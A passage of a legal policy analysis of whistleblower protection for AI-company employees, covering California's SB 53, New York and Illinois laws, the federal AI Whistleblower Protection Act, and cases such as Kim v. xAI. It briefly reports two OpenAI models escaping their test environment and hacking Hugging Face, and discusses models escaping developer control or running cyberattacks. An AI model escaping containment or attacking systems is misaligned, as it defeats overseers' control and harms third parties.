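A catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material" risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight; or escaping the control of its developer or user.

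| Danger | Catastrophic risk? |
|---|---|
| The model could give a terrorist expert help in releasing a virus that kills thousands | Yes |
| The model could carry out a cyberattack without human oversight and destroy $2 billion of property | Yes |
| A criminal could direct the model to carry out the same attack | Probably not |
| The model could escape its developer's control and kill 40 people | No |
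| The model's bad medical advice could kill 500 people, one at a time | No |

The law also excludes risks from lawful federal activity and from information that is already public in a similar form elsewhere.

An employee needs only reasonable cause to believe that the danger exists. Tracy Rosenberg of the privacy group Oakland Privacy therefore overstated the burden when she told the San Francisco Public Press that an employee would need "a crystal ball" to prove how much damage a risk would cause. But the employee still has to estimate the size of a disaster that has never happened, and could lose their protection if they make a mistake. LawAI expects this uncertainty to discourage reports.

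The threshold fits the earlier argument for interim protection, which was strongest for dangers of around $1 billion. But that argument also justified paid leave for some dangers of $100 million, and section 1107.1 protects a warning about a danger of that size only if the warning also reveals a breach of SB 53.

Reporting a breach of SB 53 is often easier than reporting a danger, because the employee doesn't have to estimate how many people might die. The law forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk and requires a large developer to follow the safety framework it publishes. If the framework commits the developer to a certain test and managers skip it, any employee can report that.

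An employee cannot report a violation of SB 53 when the law has no rule for the problem. In July 2026, two models that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the incident fell outside California's disclosure rules and that OpenAI revealed it voluntarily. If OpenAI had kept quiet, an employee who reported the break-in could not have said that the company had failed to file a required report. A covered employee could have argued that the break-in showed a risk of something far worse. Other employees would have had to point to another law, such as one against hacking.

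In August OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation. The changes Constantin describes do not directly concern whistleblowers, but they would add duties for developers, and employees could report breaches of those duties.

### Whom the employee can tell

Section 1107.1 protects reports to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager with authority over the employee, or another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem. Employees need not report to the company first.

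The list is unclear in places. Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, notes that it does not specify whether "Attorney General" means California's or the federal one, and LawAI thinks that "federal authority" may exclude members of Congress. The list also omits the state's Office of Emergency Services, which receives companies' reports of critical safety incidents. Employees are therefore protected if they report a breach of law to that office, but not if they report a danger that breaks no law. Journalists and outside evaluators are not on the list either, even when the danger is imminent. The omission of evaluators is relevant to OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in October 2026.

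An employee can give the Attorney General the full technical evidence without publishing it. LawAI criticises the external channels for not guaranteeing confidentiality. However, covered employees can use the Attorney General's existing whistleblower hotline, and according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), officials must keep the caller's identity and information confidential during their initial review.

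The federal trade secret immunity described earlier covers only reports of suspected legal violations. A covered employee who gives the Attorney General secret files about a danger that breaks no law may therefore be protected from dismissal but not from a federal trade secret claim. Giving the Attorney General only a list of the relevant files would be safer, although the Attorney General may have no power to demand the files if nobody has broken a law.

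The Attorney General may not be able to do much about the danger either. LawAI finds no clear mandate for the office to intervene unless there is a legal violation. Ganz and Koch's *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI* cites a survey of employees at frontier AI companies in which every respondent had little or no confidence that the government would understand their concerns and act on them. The office has since announced that it is hiring an AI expert. One expert would help, but reports about biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control require different kinds of expertise.

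### The anonymous channel

Large frontier developers must let covered employees report anonymously inside the company. Each month, the company must tell the employee how its investigation is going and what it has done. It must also share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors at least quarterly, except for any officer or director accused in a report.

These updates address a common complaint from whistleblowers that the company ignored them. They also help an employee decide when to go to the Attorney General. But SB 53 sets no deadline for finishing the investigation, so a company could report every month for a year that it is still investigating.

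An employee needs only a good-faith belief that there is a danger or a breach to use the channel, but protection from retaliation requires reasonable cause. LawAI explains that an employee whose belief is sincere but unreasonable can therefore use the channel properly and still have no claim under section 1107.1 if the company identifies and punishes them. The company may easily identify the reporter, because few people are likely to know about a particular test and SB 53 does not forbid the company from looking.

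Anonymity can also make retaliation harder to prove. As with the EU's reporting tool, an employee should keep a record that links them to the report, in case they later need to show that the company had worked out who they were.

### A temporary order from a judge

The burden of proof at trial is the same as in aviation law. The employee must meet the contributing-factor test, and the developer must prove its defence by clear and convincing evidence.

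Subdivision (h) of section 1107.1 lets an employee seek relief before trial. The employee must first start a lawsuit or an administrative proceeding over the retaliation, then petition a superior court (California's ordinary trial court) and notify the developer. The judge must consider the "chilling effect", the risk that colleagues who see the punishment will keep quiet about dangers they have noticed. If the employee shows reasonable cause to believe that the developer retaliated, the judge must grant "appropriate" relief.

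This is a low standard, much closer to the miners' test than to the British one. California also lets the employee go directly to a judge, without waiting for an agency to investigate as OSHA does. But the law sets no fixed timetable, so a busy court could still take months.

The text does not mention reinstatement, pay or access to the company's systems. It lets the judge grant what is "just and proper", which probably allows paid leave without access if the employee poses a real security risk. The two sides could also disagree about company shares, which can be worth more to an AI researcher than a salary. An order that restores the employee's pay but does not let their shares keep vesting could leave much of the punishment in place.

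The temporary order lasts until a court or agency makes a determination, or until a time the judge sets. If the state's Labor Commissioner issues a citation against the company, the order can continue while the company seeks review of the citation. Because the judge can set an end date, California's law makes short, renewable orders possible, which British interim relief does not.

Subdivision (i) keeps the order in force during an appeal, although an appeal in California normally suspends the order being challenged. Because the order comes from a court, the judge can punish a company that disobeys it. The two Exxon analysts had no such means of enforcing their preliminary order, which came from the Labor Department.

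The order does not stop the developer from disciplining or dismissing the employee for conduct "unrelated to the claim of the retaliation", such as harassing a colleague. Cases are harder when the conduct is connected with the report, such as copying files to support it. An employer could call the copying a separate offence, but it is hard to see how it is "unrelated" if the employee copied only the files needed to support the report.

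These provisions protect the employee during the retaliation case, but section 1107.1 does not require the developer to keep them in the same job while it investigates the danger. A developer can transfer or dismiss someone the day after they report if the report played no part in the decision. If a judge rules for the company in the retaliation case, the order ends, even if nobody has yet established whether the model is safe.

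### Where the order came from

The legislature copied these rules almost word for word from sections 1102.61 and 1102.62 of the Labor Code. Section 1102.61 lets any employee suing under section 1102.5 ask for temporary relief (Public.Law, *Labor Code section 1102.61*). Section 1102.62 contains the same reasonable-cause test, duty to consider the chilling effect, exception for unrelated misconduct and rule about appeals (FindLaw, *California Code, Labor Code*).

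Both date from SB 306, a 2017 law. Before then, a worker who wanted such an order generally had to show irreparable harm, a likelihood of winning, and that these outweighed the harm to the employer, according to Fisher Phillips' *Governor Brown Signs Bill to Significantly Alter California Retaliation Law*. Lost wages are difficult to present as irreparable harm because a court can order the employer to pay them later. SB 306 replaced this test with reasonable cause. According to LegiScan's *CA SB306*, the law also let the Labor Commissioner ask for an order, which could spare some workers the cost of a lawyer.

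In *California Retaliation Law Altered to Favor Employees* (2017), the law firm Goodwin warned employers that they might have to work with a reinstated employee during "the many months" of a retaliation case. It also objected that the chilling effect is a factor that can only favour the employee. This is true, but a judge can still consider the employer's interests when deciding what relief is "appropriate".

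### The engineer in California

Suppose the engineer works for a large frontier developer in California, and the altered test measured whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. The engineer runs such tests as part of the job, and so is very likely a covered employee. Telling a manager on day 0 was a protected disclosure if the engineer had reasonable cause to believe the report revealed a catastrophic danger or a breach of SB 53.

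The breach may be easier to show than a catastrophic danger. If the company's published framework requires accurate testing, altering the results probably violated the framework. If the company then published the altered results, it probably also made a false statement about catastrophic risk. To show a catastrophic danger, the engineer would need evidence of what the model could do, such as an original test result in which it gave expert-level help.

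The engineer could probably go to court over the suspension on day 10, rather than having to wait for the dismissal, as in Britain. If the engineer instead sues and petitions on day 35 and the judge takes four weeks to decide, the decision would come on day 63.

| Day | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | Engineer reports the altered test to a manager |
| 10 | Company suspends the engineer |
| 30 | Company dismisses the engineer for "mishandling information" |
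| 35 | Engineer sues and petitions for temporary relief |
| 63 | Judge grants the order |
| 120 | Company finishes its inquiry into the test, and the order continues |
| 400 | The retaliation case ends, and so does the temporary order |

The engineer would be out of the job for 33 days instead of 370. At $250,000 a year, pay from day 63 to day 400 would cost the company about $231,000. Section 1107.1 does not require the engineer to repay that money if they lose the case.

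The engineer would have a good chance of getting the order, for the same reasons as under the miners' test, unless the company could show that it had begun the dismissal before day 0.

An engineer on another team who saw the altered results would be in a weaker position. They could still report the breach of SB 53 and ask for the same order under section 1102.61. But if the company had broken no rule, neither section would protect them, even if the model could kill thousands of people.

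### What retaliation costs the developer

LawAI finds that the maximum penalty for retaliation under SB 53 is $10,000, which a developer with $500 million in annual revenue takes in about every ten and a half minutes. The maximum for breaking the law's other main rules is $1 million per violation.

The employee's own lawsuit could cost a company far more than the $10,000 penalty. Section 1107.1 lets the court award legal fees to an employee who wins, but Luskin criticises it for not specifying back pay, compensation or punitive damages, and for still allowing agreements that send disputes to private arbitration. But the section's remedies add to those of other state laws, and California's judge-made claim for dismissals that offend public policy can bring punitive damages. That claim may deter companies more than the penalty does, since Johnson and colleagues found that injuries fell after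 state courts adopted it.

### How coverage shrank

The first California bill on frontier AI, SB 1047, would have protected whistleblowers among nearly everyone who worked on the models, including contractors and advisers. Governor Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 and asked a group of experts for advice. They recommended covering all employees, contractors and third parties, according to the San Francisco Public Press.

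SB 53 was also broad at first. The version the California Senate Judiciary Committee analysed in April 2025 protected all employees of a developer and already contained the temporary order. It set a higher threshold for deaths and injuries, more than 100 people, but did not require them to result from a single incident, and it counted cyberattacks whether or not a human directed them. The committee had received no timely opposition. A later draft extended protection to contractors, board members and corporate officers.

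Amendments made between 2 and 5 September 2025 limited the protection to covered employees. Ganz and Koch write that the legislature also cut protection for outside evaluators at the last minute. Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, later said he could not recall the details. His office had discussed the bill with TechNet, an industry group, and had received "technical assistance" from Anthropic, but the public record does not show who asked for which change.

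Sunny Gandhi of Encode, which co-sponsored the bill, defended a narrow law. He told the Public Press that if too many people had protection, more would use it unfairly, and that AI companies had legitimate concerns about trade secrets and bad publicity. LawAI adds that employees who manage these risks are likely to make better-informed reports.

The trade secret argument does not justify limiting protection to certain jobs. The law protects disclosures only to managers, certain colleagues and government officials, so a contractor who gave secrets to a newspaper would be unprotected even if the law covered contractors. The worry about misuse is more serious, as the Hamburg experiment showed. But section 1107.1 already requires reasonable cause, and a person's job title is a poor indicator of honesty. A contractor hired to attack the model may know more about its dangers than most covered employees.

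The limit on jobs also lets the company dispute at the interim hearing whether the dismissed person was "responsible" for a risk. The two sides may have to argue this before a judge can consider why the developer dismissed that person.

### The xAI engineer's suit

SB 53 might have changed Devin Kim's suit against xAI. Kim joined the company in April 2024, and xAI dismissed him on 15 September 2025, two weeks before Newsom signed the Act, so he could not rely on section 1107.1 when he sued in June 2026. He now runs a think tank on AI safety, according to Reuters' *Musk's xAI accused of illegally firing engineer who raised safety concerns* (2026).

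Sanford Heisler Sharp McKnight's *Complaint Kim v. xAI and SpaceX* (2026), filed on Kim's behalf, gives his account of his dismissal. From December 2024, Kim complained that xAI was neglecting the safety of its chatbot, Grok. He warned that it could help people make bombs or biological weapons, and in July 2025 he proposed stronger tests. He also found that Grok discriminated between racial groups, and sent the legal department a report on this. On 12 September he briefed Elon Musk. Three days later, co-founder Jimmy Ba told him that the safety project was "not working out" and dismissed him. Bloomberg's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026) notes that Kim was due to give a presentation on safety to the company's leaders.

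Because section 1102.5 covers only breaches of law, the complaint has to connect each warning to a statute. It cites a federal law on spreading information about explosives and weapons of mass destruction for the warning about weapons, and state policy on AI and consumer protection law for the one about bias. The company can dispute whether Grok's answers would break any of these laws, and whether Kim could reasonably have thought so.

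Under section 1107.1, Kim could have reported the danger of biological weapons directly if he was a covered employee. He probably was after July 2025, when he moved to the safety team full-time. Whether he was covered before that is less clear, because he had been running research tools. His warnings about racial bias would never have qualified as reports of a catastrophic risk.

Kim could have sought temporary relief under the 2017 rules, but his complaint asks for damages. He filed it 267 days after xAI dismissed him, when an order reinstating him might have been of little use. On the night of his dismissal, he had asked Musk to reinstate him and received no answer. The complaint also alleges that xAI dismissed him partly to stop his shares from vesting, a loss that a quick court order might have prevented.

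As of early December 2026, no court appears to have ruled on a temporary order under section 1107.1, so the meanings of "covered employee" and "appropriate" relief remain untested.

### New York and Illinois

New York considered similar protection and dropped it. The May 2025 version of the state's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) bill would have let workers ask a court for temporary relief and set a penalty of up to $10,000 per employee for retaliation, according to Whistleblower Network News' *New York’s Proposed RAISE Act Includes Employee Protections for AI Whistleblowers* (2025). Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that it has no section on whistleblowers. The law otherwise closely follows California's and takes effect on 1 January 2027.

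Workers in New York still have the state's general whistleblower law, section 740 of the Labor Law, which protects reports of a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, with no minimum number of deaths. It also covers former employees and independent contractors, according to the New York State Department of Labor's *Notice of Employee Rights, Protections, and Obligations Under Labor Law Section 740*. A contractor who finds that a model could kill 40 people is therefore better off in New York than in California, although New York removed the specific right to seek a temporary order from its AI bill.

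Illinois copied more of California's text but left out the remedies for retaliation. Its SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, also takes effect on 1 January 2027. It forbids retaliation against covered employees, uses the same threshold for catastrophic risk and requires the same anonymous channel with monthly updates. But it does not provide for temporary orders, a special burden of proof, the employee's legal fees or a right for employees to sue under the Act. Its list of penalties for developers does not mention retaliation.

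| In the state's AI law | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on retaliation against covered employees | Yes | No | Yes |
| Anonymous channel | Yes | No | Yes |
| Temporary order on reasonable cause | Yes | No | No |
| Employee's legal fees | Yes | No | No |

An Illinois employee who loses a job would have to rely on the state's general Whistleblower Act, which SB 315 amended to protect good-faith reports of breaches of the new AI law. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, points out that the amendment does not specify who must receive the report, so it may protect employees who go to the press. Illinois may therefore protect some public disclosures that California does not, but offer less help in the months after a dismissal.

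Federal action could undo parts of all three laws. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the US attorney general to challenge state AI laws in court, and the White House has since urged Congress to override them. It was unclear in August whether these three would face a challenge, according to KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026). If SB 53 were struck down or overridden, employees in California would probably keep section 1102.5 and the temporary order that goes with it, because those rules apply to every industry. They would lose the protection for warning of a catastrophic danger that breaks no law.

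## The proposed federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act

The proposed federal law for AI whistleblowers grew out of a dispute over the contracts that OpenAI asked departing employees to sign. According to Bullock and Arnold, news broke in May 2024 that the company was pressing them to accept very broad confidentiality and non-disparagement terms. Those who refused would lose their vested equity, the shares or similar rights they had already earned. The terms would have indefinitely barred anyone who signed from criticising OpenAI, even on the basis of publicly known facts.

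Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher at OpenAI, refused to sign the company's terms, which put nearly $2 million of his equity at risk. After press coverage, OpenAI promised not to enforce the terms (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, 2026). An order preserving Kokotajlo's job would not have helped him, because he was leaving anyway and the company's hold over him was money he had already earned.

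In June 2024, Kokotajlo and twelve other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They complained that confidentiality agreements kept them from speaking. They also wrote that ordinary whistleblower protections "focus on illegal activity", whereas many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated.

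Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, wrote to OpenAI's chief executive that year about the company's allegedly illegal confidentiality agreements, according to the Office of Sen. Chuck Grassley. On 15 May 2025, Grassley, two other Republicans and three Democrats introduced the U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), S. 1792. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced a companion bill in the House.

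### Who could report, and what

The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* would protect current and former employees and independent contractors. It would apply to almost any business that pays them, with no minimum revenue or computing power. It would therefore cover a contractor hired by a developer to attack its model, whom California's SB 53 leaves out, and an engineer at a hospital that only uses AI.

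The bill protects two kinds of report. One concerns an "AI security vulnerability", a lapse in security that could let someone steal or otherwise acquire AI technology at or beyond the state of the art. An employee who finds a leading model's weights on a poorly protected server could report that before anyone has taken them.

The other concerns an "AI violation", which can be either of two things:

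- a breach of federal law connected with developing, deploying or using AI;
- a failure "to appropriately respond" to a "substantial and specific danger" that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security.

In every case the worker needs only a reasonable belief.

### Substantial and specific danger

The phrase "substantial and specific danger" comes from the whistleblower statute for federal employees, under which the air marshal Robert MacLean brought his case. Sayidali and colleagues write that courts have not read it as requiring a catastrophe. The phrase sets no minimum number of deaths, so the bill could protect a warning that a model might kill 40 people, even though 40 deaths is below SB 53's threshold.

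Bullock and Arnold give an example that shows the difference. A company's tests show that its new model, with some manipulation, will plan and carry out cyberattacks causing tens of millions of dollars in damage. Under pressure to compete, the company adds safeguards that its staff think anyone could get around, and publicly misdescribes the test results. A prosecutor might find that this breaks a law, but an employee could not count on that. The damage is also far below SB 53's $1 billion threshold. Under S. 1792, the employee could report the problem to the government without identifying a broken law.

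An employer could fairly object that nobody can tell in advance which warnings are "substantial and specific". Bullock and Arnold accept that the bill will probably not protect warnings about highly speculative harms. An engineer who reports that a model gave a novice working instructions for growing a dangerous virus has described a specific danger. A report that such models may someday escape human control is probably too speculative, although that might be the larger danger. SB 53's figures look more precise, but an employee can only guess at them in advance. Courts have at least interpreted the federal phrase for three decades, though in cases about government agencies, not software.

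The phrase "failure to appropriately respond" is a worse problem. In *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, a set of proposed amendments, Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) write that no other federal whistleblower law contains it. They argue that a whistleblower would have to establish both the danger and the inadequacy of the company's response, and that a company could present any cosmetic measure as an appropriate response. They somewhat overstate the burden, since the worker needs only a reasonable belief about both points, not proof, but the phrase would still give the company a second point to dispute.

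The wording may also leave an employee's first warning unprotected. If an employee tells a manager about a newly discovered danger and is dismissed the same day, the company can argue that the warning described no failure, because the company had not yet had a chance to respond. The bill would then protect only a later warning, which the dismissed employee may be unable to give. Gitau and colleagues would delete the phrase, which would solve both problems.

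### Who may receive the report

S. 1792 protects reports to the Attorney General, an appropriate regulatory official, a regulatory or law-enforcement agency, or any member or committee of Congress. It also protects reports to a supervisor, or to anyone else working for the employer who the worker reasonably believes can investigate or act on the problem. The bill does not limit "agency" to federal agencies, so a report to a state regulator may also be protected.

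S. 1792 does not protect disclosures to journalists, outside evaluators or the public, even when the danger is imminent or officials have done nothing. If MacLean had worked for a private AI company, the bill would have protected his call to a government watchdog but not his call to MSNBC.

The bill also protects only a "lawful act". If a worker hands over secret files about a danger that breaks no law, the company could argue that the disclosure was itself unlawful and so unprotected, because the federal immunity for disclosing trade secrets covers only suspected violations of law. Breaking a confidentiality agreement should matter much less, because no contract can waive the rights in the bill. The same clause stops an employer from forcing the worker into private arbitration first. It would have stopped OpenAI from enforcing its exit terms against a former employee who went to a regulator,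 but not against one who went to a newspaper.

### Interim protection on borrowed terms

S. 1792 sends complaints through the aviation procedure under AIR21, which includes preliminary reinstatement after OSHA's first finding. The bill contains no other interim remedy. Gitau and colleagues overlook the AIR21 procedure when they describe the bill as offering relief only once a worker has won. Workers might seldom notice the difference, though, because OSHA makes such findings rarely and late.

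The bill also keeps the procedure's defects, including the doubt over whether courts can enforce a preliminary order. A court ruled against the two Exxon analysts on that point two years before Grassley introduced S. 1792, and one sentence in the bill could have avoided the problem. The bill leaves open whether a worker who is a security risk gets nothing, as under the aviation rules, or can still get pay, as under Sarbanes-Oxley. The Labor Department would have to choose, and an AI company that guards valuable model weights would raise the issue in almost every case.

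If the department has not issued a final decision within 180 days, the worker may sue in federal court and ask for a jury, unless the worker caused the delay in bad faith. The bill allows up to six years for such a suit, and in some circumstances up to ten. However, the worker must first complain to the department, and since the bill sets no deadline for that complaint, AIR21's 90 days appear to apply. A worker who misses that deadline by relying on the six-year limit could lose both the department complaint and the right to sue.

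S. 1792 applies AIR21's burdens of proof, including the contributing-factor test, to complaints filed with the department. It does not repeat this for lawsuits, where it forbids retaliation "because of" a report. A judge might well apply the same test in both places, but a company could argue that a worker who goes to court has to prove that the report was the decisive cause. Congress could settle the question by adding a sentence that applies the same burdens to lawsuits.

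A worker who wins gets the job back with the same seniority, double back pay with interest, compensation and legal costs.

### The engineer under S. 1792

Suppose again that the engineer works for an AI developer, and the altered test measured whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. The report on day 0 would probably qualify, because altering the results hid the danger, which is hard to describe as an appropriate response to it. The suspension on day 10 counts as retaliation under the bill, however short it was.

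| Day | What happens |
|---|---|
| 35 | Engineer complains to the Labor Department |
| 95 | OSHA's finding is due, with preliminary reinstatement if it finds for the engineer |
| 120 | Last day to complain about the dismissal |
| 215 | Engineer may go to federal court |
| 340 to 640 | OSHA makes its finding, if it takes as long as in the cases of the truck driver, the tugboat captain and the Exxon analysts |

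If OSHA kept to its official timeline, the engineer would be out of work for 65 days. At OSHA's actual pace, the wait would be at least 310 days, by which time the engineer could have gone to court. A judge could order reinstatement before trial, but S. 1792, unlike California law, does not relax the usual strict test for such orders.

Double back pay helps the engineer indirectly, by giving the company a stronger reason to obey a preliminary order than ordinary back pay does. If the engineer returned on day 400 and then won, the company would owe about $507,000 on a salary of $250,000. Each further month of disobeying the order would add almost $42,000. The engineer would still have no income in the meantime.

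In California, the engineer could have obtained a temporary order from a judge by about day 63. S. 1792 would not displace California's law, so an engineer there could seek the order under state law and double back pay under federal law. The bill would do more for an engineer in a state without a comparable law.

### The defence bill and the Great American AI Act

Supporters have tried to attach the protections to larger legislation. On 24 June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, submitted amendment 6115 to the annual defence bill. The Senate ordered it "to lie on the table", the usual step for an amendment that awaits a vote (Congressional Record, 2026). Sayidali and colleagues call its protections "nearly identical" to those of S. 1792. They also say the amendment extends protection to contractors, but S. 1792 already covers contractors.

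The other proposal was the U.S. House of Representatives' *The Great American AI Act* (2026), a draft that Obernolte and Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released for comment that June. Its whistleblower section copies most of S. 1792, including the aviation procedure, the recipients, the right to sue after 180 days, double back pay and the ban on waivers. But it changes what an employee may report, dropping security vulnerabilities as a separate category and limiting an "AI violation" to breaches of federal law.

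The draft protects warnings about lawful dangers, if at all, only through a cross-reference to the statute for federal employees. It covers any "lawful disclosure or protected conduct" described in that statute, which includes disclosures of substantial and specific dangers. If courts applied this provision to private companies, the draft would be better than S. 1792 in one respect, because the federal employees' statute does not require a failure to respond. But a company could reply that the statute concerns civil servants. The sponsors' *Section-by-Section Summary*, from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, would support the company because it mentions only reports of "a violation of federal AI law". Warnings about lawful dangers prompted this legislation, so their protection should not depend on a cross-reference.

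The draft would also bar states for three years from enforcing laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. Tech Policy Press' *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) reports that this would cover the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. It is debatable whether the bar would also cover SB 53's whistleblower sections, since a ban on retaliation does not obviously regulate how a company develops a model. California's general whistleblower law would remain in force because the draft exempts laws that apply to every industry.

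The draft has nothing like California's temporary order, so the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) is wrong about interim protection when it presents the draft as raising the leading state laws against retaliation to a national standard. If section 1107.1 no longer applied, an employee who warned of a catastrophic but lawful danger could lose a remedy available within weeks and be left with a federal procedure that might not protect the warning.

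### What supporters want to change

Gitau and colleagues wrote their amendments in July 2026 for AIWI and the Center for AI Risk Management and Alignment (CARMA), a think tank. Both groups support S. 1792 and want Congress to strengthen it.

| Subject | S. 1792 | Proposed change |
|---|---|---|
| Dangers | Protects reports of a failure to respond | Protect reports of the danger itself |
| Breaches of law | Federal law only | Add state laws on AI |
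| People | Employees and contractors | Add anyone given access to a system under a written agreement |
| Helping and refusing | Protects helping an official investigation | Add helping a colleague report, and refusing an unlawful order |
| Confidentiality terms | Cannot waive the bill's rights | Forbid terms that discourage reporting |
| Timing | No presumption | Presume that punishment within 90 days of a report is retaliation |
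| Equity | Not mentioned | Include it in double back pay |
| Visas | Not mentioned | Let the worker stay and work while the complaint is pending |
| Penalties | None | Fines of up to 1% of worldwide revenue, and prison for individuals |
| Interim orders | After OSHA's first finding | Court order on reasonable cause |
| Public disclosure | Not protected | Protect it under certain conditions |

The proposal on interim orders matters most here, but it could go further. Gitau and colleagues would copy a California provision under which the state's Labor Commissioner asks a court for the order. A federal law would presumably give that task to the Labor Department, which already struggles to investigate on time. California also lets employees petition a judge themselves, and Congress should copy that provision.

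The value of the final remedy could depend on whether back pay includes equity. Engineers at Anthropic report median pay of about $557,000 a year, of which 44 to 57 percent is equity. If a court excluded equity, an engineer paid half in shares would receive double the other half, which only equals the pay lost, so the doubling would not penalize the employer. The engineer would also miss out on any rise in the value of the missing shares. A California court recently held that stock options are not "wages", so it is uncertain whether equity would count. Sayidali and colleagues would go beyond back pay and expressly define taking away equity as retaliation, which is what Kokotajlo was threatened with.

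The proposed ban on silencing terms follows the SEC's Rule 21F-17. It would help people who never report because they believe a contract forbids it, whereas S. 1792 helps only those who already know the contract is unenforceable. One penalty under the SEC's rule in fiscal year 2024 was $18 million.

California already has the 90-day presumption. Sayidali and colleagues describe a case it might have affected, in which OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said the dismissal had nothing to do with her concerns and accused her of discriminating against a male employee, which she denies. A presumption would have required OpenAI to prove its account. It could also encourage workers who expect dismissal to file a report first, as the Hamburg experiment showed, though the company could still rebut the presumption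 with records from before the report.

Outside evaluators need different protection because the developer can end their work without dismissing anyone. A developer may give a testing organisation access to an unreleased model without paying it, so the organisation's staff are neither employees nor contractors of the developer. Gitau and colleagues argue for covering evaluators, citing *Lawson v. FMR*, a 2014 Supreme Court decision that applied Sarbanes-Oxley to employees of a listed company's contractors. Their case is strong, but reinstatement would force a developer to reopen an unreleased model to people it distrusts. Compensation, or access for another evaluator, would often be a better remedy.

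The visa proposal is a form of interim protection. Many AI researchers can stay in the United States only while an employer sponsors them, so if they are dismissed they can lose the right to live there as well as their salary. The proposal would let someone with credible, documented evidence of retaliation stay and work for up to two years, with renewals while the complaint continues. Like interim pay, this gives people a reason to file weak claims, so requiring documents is a sensible check.

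The criminal penalties go too far as drafted. Deliberate retaliation would carry up to a year in prison, or up to five years if the worker had reported a substantial and specific danger. The bill is mainly meant to protect such reports, so the five-year maximum could usually apply. The fine would deter companies without creating this problem. It could reach $50 million for a company with $5 billion in revenue, compared with $10,000 under SB 53.

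Gitau and colleagues would protect public disclosure in three situations: when an earlier report has not led to adequate action within a reasonable time, when the danger is serious and imminent, and when official routes would be futile or lead to retaliation or concealment. Disclosures of classified information would not be protected. The proposal closely follows the EU's Article 15 but replaces its fixed periods with a "reasonable" one, so a worker could not calculate when it would be safe to speak. It also has no rule on working technical detail, and Congress would need to add one limiting disclosures to what the warning requires.

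### Trade secrets and overlap with state law

Bullock and Arnold acknowledge that a whistleblower law without limits could let disgruntled employees pass technical secrets to competitors. They reply that S. 1792 protects disclosures only to officials and people inside the company. This answers the worry about competitors but is less convincing about dangerous information, because the bill lets a worker give a complete method of attack to any member of Congress, even one whose office knows little about handling it. The bill could name an office with secure storage and technical staff to receive such material, and protect only general warnings sent elsewhere.

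Employers may also object that states already protect these workers, and that a federal law would add another set of deadlines and definitions. Representative Erin Houchin, who backed the Great American AI Act, warned of "a patchwork of fifty different state laws". But that patchwork is also the best argument for a federal minimum, because most states protect only reports of legal violations, and an engineer's protection should not depend on which office the company assigned them to. S. 1792 would reduce those differences without removing stronger rules in California or New York.

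Bullock and Arnold add that the bill imposes no affirmative duties and that a company complies simply by not retaliating. This slightly understates the burden, because a company that has not retaliated may still have to answer an investigation and, after a mistaken first finding, reinstate a worker before any hearing.

### Coxon's resignation and the state of the proposals

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from Anthropic after four months and given up his equity, wrote on X that AI developers sincerely think their technology "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Several current Anthropic employees publicly agreed. *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) reports that dozens of members of Congress then called for urgent action. Lieu promoted a bill to require a "kill switch" in AI systems, Senator Bernie Sanders promised a bill to pause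 advanced AI, and others proposed a select committee. Republican leaders showed no sign of urgency, and the House had only four session days left before the election.

The responses that Solender describes do not include the whistleblower bill, even though Lieu had introduced it in the House. S. 1792 would not have done much for Coxon, because he resigned, addressed the public, and gave a warning that was probably too general to count as a specific danger. It also would not have protected the employees who agreed with him on X if Anthropic had punished them for those posts. Coxon's resignation made Congress more interested in what AI employees fear but did not visibly increase its interest in protecting their jobs.

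The Senate referred S. 1792 to the Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions the day it was introduced, and the bill tracker wtfvote.us lists no later action. In mid-2025, Bullock and Arnold thought the bill was as likely to pass as any AI measure, with support from both parties and no substantial opposition from industry.

The defence bill has moved much further. On 8 December 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a negotiated text based on the version it had approved on 16 June and the one the House had passed on 22 July. Grassley and Coons submitted their amendment eight days after the committee approved its version, so the negotiated text could include their protections only if the House or the negotiators added them. The committee's announcement does not mention whistleblowers.

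The Great American AI Act began as a draft for comment, and ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework* (2026) reported that many observers did not expect it to leave committee. By December Trahan was promoting a revised bill called the FRONTIER Act, without Obernolte as a formal sponsor. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, count the FRONTIER Act among three serious proposals for a federal regulator that could block dangerous models. None of the three would override stronger state laws. Such a regulator would supply a power missing from S. 1792, which protects an engineer who reports a lawful danger but gives no agency the authority to address it.

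Any bill that has not passed will lapse when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Unless the protections become law through the defence bill before then, Grassley and his co-sponsors will have to reintroduce them in a Congress that Democrats control.

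## OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

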